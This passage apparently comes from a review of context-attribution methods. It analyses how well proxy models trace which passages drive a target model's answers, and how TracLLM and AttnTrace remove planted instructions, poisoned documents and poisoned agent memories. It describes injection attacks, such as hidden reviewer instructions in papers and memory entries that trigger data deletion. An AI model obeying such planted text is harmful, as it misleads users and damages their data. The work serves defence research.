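Two models can differ more in how they use the prompt when the answer combines several passages, since a model that can supply one of the facts from its training needs fewer of them. Even models that answer correctly can draw on the passages in different proportions. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) examined questions whose answers require two documents. It found that when a model answered the whole question correctly but failed its first step, the document for that step usually received a larger share of the credit than when the model got everything right. If the shares vary with which steps a model can answer, they will probably also vary between a strong target and a weak proxy.

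Training can also change how models treat instructions. Suppose a retrieved page tells the model to answer "Canada", and the target follows the instruction but the proxy has been trained not to. The proxy may still identify the page, as long as it assigns "Canada" a higher probability with the page than without it. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a score of 4.6. But if the proxy's training has removed the page's effect on that probability entirely, the score is zero.

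### Agreement across four families

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured agreement between families for passages, which had been an open question. They compared eleven models: four from Llama, four from Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Their main test used BoolQ, in which a model reads a short passage and answers a question with "true" or "false". They deleted one sentence at a time and scored it by how far the log-odds of "true" against "false" moved. For each pair of models, they then computed r², the share of the variation in one model's scores explained by a straight-line fit to the other model's scores.

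The median r² over all 55 pairs of models was 0.45 (a correlation of 0.67). Individual pairs ranged from 0.03 to 0.83, and the highest was Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, two versions of nearly the same model. Noise explains little of the disagreement. Chlenski and colleagues ran each model five more times, and the results implied that even the noisiest pair could have reached an r² of 0.91 despite the noise.

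Belonging to the same family helped only a little.

| Task | Same family (13 pairs) | Different families (42 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.489 | 0.439 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 0.371 | 0.307 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 0.304 | 0.247 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 0.326 | 0.259 |
| RACE | 0.394 | 0.320 |
| WinoGrande | 0.077 | 0.167 |

In ANLI, models judge whether one text follows from another; in RACE, they answer reading-comprehension questions; and in WinoGrande, they fill in a blank in a sentence. ANLI and RACE have more than two possible answers, so their figures come from an extension of r² and aren't comparable with the other rows. The same-family pairs also differ in size, and three of the 13 involve Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which agreed poorly with every other model. Pairs matched for size might show a larger effect of family.

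These values are far below those in *AttriBoT*, even for similar models. Llama-3.1-8B's correlation of 0.94 with Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA corresponds to an r² of 0.88. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-8B's median r² with three larger Llama models was 0.45. The tasks probably account for much of the gap. An answer to a HotpotQA question often repeats a name from the prompt, and any model that can copy will assign the name a lower probability once the sentence containing it is removed. A BoolQ answer of "true" or "false" requires a model to evaluate the evidence, which two models can do differently.

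Agreement also depends on how finely researchers divide the text. With single words instead of sentences, the median r² on BoolQ fell to 0.17. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compared the three most important words for pairs of Llama-2 models, dividing the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across the two lists. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the 70B and 13B models scored 0.21 with LIME and 0.57 with SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. This means they shared roughly one of their top three words with LIME and two with SHAP. Since the models were the same, the difference came from the method. LIME's random sampling may be partly responsible, because it can also change the top words between two runs on one model.

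Chlenski and colleagues also replaced the general instructions at the start of 400 ANLI prompts with ten alternatives and measured how each model's log-odds shifted. The shifts were only weakly correlated between models, with an average r² of 0.09. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave very similar answers under any one set of instructions, with an r² of 0.84, but the r² between their shifts was also below 0.1. So two models from one company can give similar answers and still react differently to a change of instructions. The test changed the developer's instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about instructions that an attacker hides in a retrieved page.

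### Finding the relevant passage or the one the target used

A proxy and a target may agree only because both found the passage that answers the question. A person would pick the same passage without knowing anything about the target. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call finding relevant text corroborative attribution, and it is contributive only if the target used that text.

Results in *AttriBoT* suggest this problem. Liu and colleagues compared their approximations with the target's scores and with HotpotQA's human labels, which mark the sentences that support each answer. The fast approximations stayed closer to the human labels than to the target's own scores. At a 300-fold speed-up, mean average precision against the human labels was only 10% lower than with exact LOO. Small models are evidently good at finding relevant sentences, and part of their agreement with the target may come from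 that skill alone.

Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-14B as a proxy for GPT-4o. They ranked the BoolQ prompts by *support*, which is how strongly Qwen's own answer depends on a single sentence of the passage. The two models had the same top sentence on 82% of the prompts in the highest-support third and 47% of the rest. On the high-support prompts, picking a sentence at random would match GPT-4o 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would match 63% of the time. Word overlap, which requires no model, can therefore achieve most of the proxy's agreement with GPT-4o on these prompts.

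The pattern was similar for all six hosted targets and with Llama-3.1-8B as the proxy, as expected if agreement is highest when an answer depends on one sentence. On high-support prompts, Qwen also matched the targets more often when it answered "true" (80% to 90% of the time) than when it answered "false" (53% to 68%). A passage usually states in one sentence what makes an answer true, but an answer may be false because of something the passage never mentions, which deleting text from the passage cannot reveal.

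An investigator can measure support using only the proxy, and so can use it to decide which explanations to trust. The proxy's confidence in its answer is not a good substitute, because the models shared a top sentence on 57% of the prompts where Qwen was most confident and 61% of the others. Comparing models' answers is a reasonable first step in choosing between proxies, because pairs of models with similar log-odds also tended to have similar sentence scores.

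Similar attention patterns are poor evidence that two models use a prompt in the same way. Average attention to each sentence had a median r² of 0.90 between the open models. Yet within passages, one model's attention explained at most 3% of the variation in another's LOO scores, and 12% to 14% when Chlenski and colleagues ignored whether a sentence raised or lowered the log-odds. This matters for methods that use a proxy's attention to explain a closed model. But *AttnTrace* combines attention weights differently, so its scores may track influence more closely than these simple averages.

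### Prompts on which the models answer differently

Prompts on which the two models disagree are a stricter test of whether the proxy can explain the target's answers. If the target gives a wrong answer and the proxy gives the right one, the passage that supports the right answer may not be the one that caused the target's error.

Chlenski and colleagues report such cases for Qwen's high-support prompts. When a target answered wrongly and Qwen made the same mistake, the two models had the same top sentence 66% to 80% of the time, depending on the target. When Qwen answered correctly, they matched only 40% to 49% of the time, about as rarely as on prompts with weak support. In more than half of these cases, the proxy would therefore point an investigator to a plausible sentence that was not the main basis for the target's mistake. But the two sets of prompts may differ in other ways. Questions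 that mislead both models may contain one especially misleading sentence, which would make agreement more likely.

BoolQ also can't show whether giving the proxy the target's answer helps. The log-odds of "false" are the negative of the log-odds of "true", so ranking sentences by the size of their effect on the proxy gives the same order for either answer. With longer answers, the order can depend on which answer is being explained. Liu and colleagues did give their proxies the target's response, but their averages don't separate prompts on which the proxy would have given the same answer from those on which it would have answered differently.

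A fuller test would use free-text answers:

1. Collect prompts on which the target and the proxy give different answers.
2. Run LOO on the target to find the passage that its answer depends on most.
3. Run LOO on the proxy twice, once for the target's answer and once for the proxy's own.
4. Have people mark the most relevant passage without seeing any scores.
5. Compare the proxy with the target on the prompts where the target's top passage is *not* the relevant one.

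Suppose the target's top passage is the relevant one in 140 of 200 prompts. A proxy that always picks the relevant passage agrees with the target on those 140 prompts, or 70%, but on none of the other 60. Another proxy might agree on 100 of the 140 and 40 of the 60, which is also 70%. Only the second proxy can identify what the target used when that differs from what a person would expect.

People should mark relevance because models can make the same mistakes about it. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 labelled 160 examples from a benchmark of whether sources support statements. Their agreement with each other was 0.83 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human labels was only about 0.47.

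Step 2 needs the target model's probabilities. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their services don't return probabilities. For such a model, a researcher could delete each passage, have the model answer several times, and count how often it repeats its original answer. That reference would be coarser and would take many more runs, but it would come from the target model.

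## Whether defence results carry over to other models

A defence based on attribution starts when a user reports a wrong answer or a fact-checking system flags it. The developer deletes the K highest-ranked passages from the prompt and runs the model again. The defence has worked if the model no longer gives the attacker's answer.

Attack success after removal can mislead on its own, because a model sometimes gives the attacker's chosen answer without any attack. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B did so on 17% of HotpotQA questions. A rate of 19% after removal therefore means that almost nothing is left of the attack. If w is the success rate without an attack, b the rate before removal and a the rate after it, the share of the attack's effect that removal undoes is:

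$$\text{share undone}=\frac{b-a}{b-w}$$

The table shows this applied to TracLLM on Llama-3.1-8B. In each test, the researchers planted three instructions or poisoned documents, then removed the five passages that TracLLM ranked highest.

| Data | No attack | Before removal | After removal | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, instructions | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 96% |
| NarrativeQA, instructions | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 98% |
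| QMSum, instructions | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 100% |
| NQ, documents | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 96% |
| HotpotQA, documents | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 96% |
| MS MARCO, documents | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 77% |

The weak result on MS MARCO comes from the same model and method as the other rows, so how well a defence works can depend on the data even when the model stays fixed. Testing many models on only one dataset would not show this.

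### Six models with TracLLM, twelve with AttnTrace

Wang and colleagues repeated the MuSiQue test on five more models. For GPT-4o-mini, they compared answers by their BLEU scores instead of using probabilities.

| Model | Recall | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| Qwen-1.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
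| Mistral-7B | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The rate without an attack is reported only for Llama-3.1-8B, where it is zero. It is probably close to zero for the other models too, since *AttnTrace* reports at most 0.01 for twelve models on the same dataset.

The *AttnTrace* results cover planted instructions on MuSiQue and poisoned documents on NQ, again with three planted texts and five passages removed.

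| Model | Instructions, no attack | Before removal | After removal | Documents, no attack | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.02 | left out | left out | left out |
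| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Claude-Haiku-3 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
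| Claude-Haiku-3.5 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

The published precision of 0.65 for Qwen-2.5-7B on poisoned documents cannot be right, because with three poisoned documents and five returned, the maximum is 0.60. Its row in the results also nearly repeats the one for planted instructions, so it may be a copying error.

For planted instructions, removal undoes at least 95% of the attack's effect on every model. For poisoned documents, it undoes at least 98% on ten of the eleven remaining models. The exception is Llama-3.1-70B, where removal undid only 83% of the effect. This model gave the attacker's answer to 11% of questions after removal, compared with 3% without an attack. AttnTrace missed a tenth of the poisoned documents on it, the largest share on any of these models, and some of the missed documents probably still worked. Missed documents do not always matter, since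 AttnTrace missed 7% on Claude-Haiku-3.5 and attack success still fell below the rate without an attack.

Each rate comes from about 100 questions. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, so the differences between models in the after-removal rates for planted instructions are not reliable evidence of which model is easiest to defend.

### Tracing closed models with an open one

For the closed models, *AttnTrace* ranked the passages with Llama-3.1-8B, deleted the top five and had each closed model answer again. Because GPT-5 itself produced the new answers, the fall from 0.60 to 0.00 on that model is direct evidence that the deleted passages caused its wrong answers.

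Deleting text at random would not produce such a fall. On NQ, the prompt has 50 documents, three of them poisoned, and deleting five at random would remove all three about once in 2,000 tries.

The open proxy did not noticeably weaken the defence. Recall for planted instructions was 0.87–0.92 on the six closed models and 0.88–0.93 on the four Llama and Qwen models. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, had the largest leftover effect in the table.

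This is better than the moderate agreement between models on ordinary passages would suggest, but finding planted text is easier. Planted instructions repeat the question and the attacker's answer, so they stand out to any model that reads the response alongside the prompt. Llama itself also follows the same instructions in 77% of cases. The proxy only has to put a few planted passages in its top five, and it can order the other hundred or so passages quite differently from the target.

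*AttnTrace* also includes a more realistic case. Reporters at Nikkei found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to be positive. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed one of these papers for *AttnTrace*, it strongly recommended acceptance. Llama-3.1-8B then traced the review through 18,350 words in 36 seconds and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first. The review was long and did not simply repeat an answer from the planted text. However, this is a single example, and *AttnTrace* does not report a second review written without the passage.

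### Why the results look so uniform

Some of the similarity between models comes from the design of the tests. On NQ, the maximum possible precision is 0.60, so a method that finds nearly every document it should will score close to that on any model. AttnTrace scores between 0.54 and 0.60 on all eleven. Similarly, attack success after removal cannot fall much below the rate without an attack.

The defence also works when the tracing is incomplete. On Mistral-7B, TracLLM found 82% of the malicious passages, which left about 0.7 per document, yet the attack succeeded only 5% of the time. Many of the missed passages were probably fragments of instructions that were split when the text was divided into passages, and such fragments may not work on their own.

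A test that used sentences instead of 100-word passages supports this explanation. The three instructions covered between six and seven sentences on average, but AttnTrace could return only five, and recall fell to 0.69. Attack success after removal was still only 0.03. Deleting half an instruction can stop an attack as well as deleting all of it, so methods of clearly different quality may work equally well as defences.

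Models also differ in which attacks succeed on them, and so in which cases the researchers trace. Planted instructions worked on Claude-Haiku-3 in 38% of cases and on Qwen-2-7B in 86%. After removal, the success rate is 0.03 on both models, which is about 8% of the original rate for Claude and 3% for Qwen. The cases on Claude may also be easier or harder to trace than those on Qwen. Comparing the models only on documents where the attack succeeded on all of them would remove this difference in cases, but neither paper does so.

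The attack texts are mostly fixed templates. *AttnTrace* tests six versions of the planted instruction, all on Llama-3.1-8B, and the defence reduces attack success from between 0.57 and 0.86 to at most 0.03. Five of the versions only add text to the same basic instruction, so the six results provide less varied evidence than six unrelated attacks would. Attackers who know about a defence can also adapt their texts to it. AttnTrace remained effective in the paper's own tests of such attackers, but those tests used only Llama-3.1-8B.

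Newer models may change which attacks are worth tracing. GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest target model in either paper. *AttnTrace* describes current leading models as relatively robust to attacks that split the instruction into parts. Testing tracing on these attacks required removing the user's own instruction from the prompt. As models learn to ignore familiar templates, the attacks that still succeed will be different, and results on the templates are a weak guide to how well a defence will trace them.

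Both papers include one test with an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The agent works with health records and retrieves 50 past experiences from its memory before it acts. Three of the 50 were planted to make it take a harmful action, such as deleting data. Removing five experiences with either method lowered attack success from 0.74–0.93 to at most 0.07. The test used only Llama-3.1-8B, so it allows no comparison across models. Answering again also helps little once the agent has deleted the data, although tracing can still show which memory entry to remove.

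### What removal does to the rest of the answer

Attack success measures only whether the attacker's answer appears. A model that replies "I don't know" or gives a different wrong answer after removal therefore counts as defended. Neither paper reports how often the model answers correctly after removal.

The defence deletes harmless documents as well as poisoned ones. If it removes five documents and only three are poisoned, at least two of those removed are harmless, and one of them may contain the correct answer.

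In an experiment without an attacker, Wang and colleagues hid made-up statements in a long text, asked Llama-3.1-8B about them, and used TracLLM to trace the correct answers. Removing the top five passages lowered accuracy from 0.76 to zero. Removal worked as intended, but it deleted the evidence for correct answers. A developer who ran the defence on every response would lose correct answers as well as bad ones.

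The defence depends on somebody noticing the wrong answer first. Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time and users report half of the wrong answers. Even if removal fixes every reported case, the attack still succeeds 40% of the time. Published attack success rates after removal treat every successful attack as reported. The share that users actually report may differ between models, for example because a more fluent model may make a false answer sound more convincing.

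### Adding a detector

A detector that looks for malicious text could replace the user's report, but detectors often fail on long prompts. *AttnTrace* proposes running attribution first and giving the detector only the three highest-ranked passages. The researchers tried this on MuSiQue with two existing detectors:

| Detector | False alarms on clean prompts | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
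| DataSentinel alone | 100% | 0% |
| DataSentinel on three passages | 6% | 0% to 21% |
| AttentionTracker alone | 13% | 0% to 64% |
| AttentionTracker on three passages | 6% | 0% to 21% |

The ranges cover six versions of the planted instruction. DataSentinel, a detector based on a fine-tuned language model, flagged every long prompt as malicious, so it was useless on its own for this task. AttentionTracker checks the attention weights for signs that an instruction in the text has displaced the original one. Its results on the full prompts may be slightly worse than they could have been, because the researchers ran out of memory and had to split each prompt into 2,000-word chunks.

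An error rate of 6% is a large improvement but still high for everyday use. If one prompt in 1,000 contains an attack, the detector raises about 60 false alarms for each real attack. Attribution also takes 10 to 20 seconds per response, though *AttnTrace* estimates about one second for each of its 30 subsets, which could run in parallel.

All of these results come from Llama-3.1-8B. The share of missed attacks would probably be similar on other models, because AttnTrace's recall was similar on them. The false-alarm rate is harder to predict, because the top three passages on a clean prompt are whatever the model used for its answer, and some models may rely more on passages that look like instructions.

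The experiment also doesn't show that AttnTrace is the best method for choosing the passages. The detectors may have improved simply because they received less text. A useful comparison would be to choose three passages by single-text contribution, which takes about a fifth of the time.

### Working on every model and beating rivals on every model

TracLLM and AttnTrace both worked as defences on nearly every model tested, so a developer has good reason to expect either to stop simple planted instructions on a similar model. But the results do not show that either is a better defence than other methods on any model, because neither paper reports attack success after removal for another method. The comparisons with other methods use precision and recall.

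The two papers can be compared with each other on four models they share. For planted instructions, attack success after removal was:

| Model | TracLLM | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.00 | 0.01 |

AttnTrace and TracLLM each do better on two models, by one or two documents in 100. Attack success rates before removal differ by up to 0.08 between the papers for the same model, so the two sets of attacks were not identical. AttnTrace's main advantage is speed, since it takes about a twentieth of TracLLM's time on these documents.

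Simpler methods might work as well as TracLLM. With three planted instructions on Llama-3.1-8B, single-text contribution has a recall of 0.84, which is within the range of TracLLM's recall on the six models it was tested on. On those six models, attack success was at most 0.06 after the defence. Recall does not determine attack success exactly, but single-text contribution would probably stop most of these attacks too, and it takes a few seconds per output.

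Telling good defences apart would take harder or larger tests. Distinguishing a leftover rate of 0.01 from one of 0.03 with reasonable confidence would require roughly 800 documents per method if each method had its own sample. It would take less work to let the defender remove fewer passages. If an attacker plants three texts and the defender may delete only three, a single mistake leaves a working planted text in the prompt, so differences in ranking quality become visible. Attacks whose parts work only in combination would also separate the methods, since single-text contribution finds few of those parts.

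### Removing training examples and retraining

The equivalent defence for training data is to remove suspect examples and retrain the model. Jiao and colleagues did this for the simple version of their toxicity task, which hides a few unsafe examples among harmless chats. For each of four filters, they removed the 30 examples it ranked as most suspect, retrained the model, and gave it harmful requests. GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5. "Attack success" here means the share of responses rated 5, the rating for fully carrying out the request.

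Two filters, LESS and representation similarity, depend on the model being trained. The WildGuard classifier and GradSafe, which flags text whose gradients resemble those of known unsafe text, rank the examples the same way for every model. The table gives attack success in per cent, averaged over the three datasets.

| Training data | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unsafe examples included | 40.7 | 46.0 | 62.2 |
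| 30 removed by LESS | 35.1 | 37.1 | 50.0 |
| 30 removed by GradSafe | 38.7 | 41.3 | 60.2 |
| 30 removed by representation similarity | 38.0 | 42.2 | 61.1 |
| 30 removed by WildGuard | 45.1 | 44.2 | 57.3 |
| No unsafe examples included | 33.3 | 36.9 | 50.0 |

The baseline matters even more here than for prompts, because models trained without any unsafe examples still carried out a third to a half of the harmful requests, and the unsafe examples added only 7 to 12 percentage points. LESS undid about three-quarters of that increase on Pythia-1B and nearly all of it on both Llama models.

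Unlike the tests on prompts, this experiment compares several filters on the same outcome, and LESS has the lowest attack success in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Some of its leads are tiny. The published percentages for XSTest-response are consistent with ten test requests and five answers to each, so LESS's two-point lead over representation similarity on Pythia-1B is a single answer. But if all four filters were equally good, one chosen in advance would have about a 1 in 260,000 chance of coming first in all nine combinations. LESS's ranking above the other three filters thus carries over between the models, as few other rankings in this field do.

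LESS was the only gradient-based attribution method in the experiment, so it may not beat gradient cosine or EK-FAC. Its lead was also less clear by GPT-4o's average rating, with another filter beating it in three of the nine combinations and tying with it in one. In at least one case, filtering with LESS did worse than not filtering. On Pythia-1B with JailbreakBench, attack success was 42.0% after LESS removed its 30 examples and 38.7% with all the unsafe examples left in.

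The ranking below first place changes with the model. WildGuard comes last on both 1B models and second on the 8B model, although it removed the same 30 examples each time. Either the models responded differently to losing those examples, or the retraining results are noisy. It is hard to tell which, because Jiao and colleagues averaged the results over five sets of answers but do not report repeating the training.

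Representation similarity found JailbreakBench's unsafe examples almost perfectly on the 8B model, so nearly all of the 30 examples it removed were unsafe. Yet attack success rose from 60% to 74%. Removing unsafe examples is unlikely to make a model that much less safe, so noise must account for some of the increase.

Results for the same model also show that a method's ability to find unsafe examples can differ from its ability to reduce unsafe behaviour. LESS was much worse than representation similarity at identifying the examples labelled unsafe, but removing the examples it selected made the model safer on all three datasets. LESS may have selected examples that strongly affected the model's behaviour regardless of their label. On ToxicChat, attacks on the 8B model succeeded 22.7% of the time after LESS filtering, compared with 32.0% for a model trained without the unsafe examples. If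 that gap is more than noise, some of the harmless-looking chats that LESS removed had also made the model more compliant.

Jiao and colleagues did not retrain models on the harder version of the task, in which attribution methods often misidentified safe refusals as unsafe examples. Filtering out these refusals could make a model less safe, so LESS's success in the simple version may not extend to training data to which developers have already added examples of safe behaviour.
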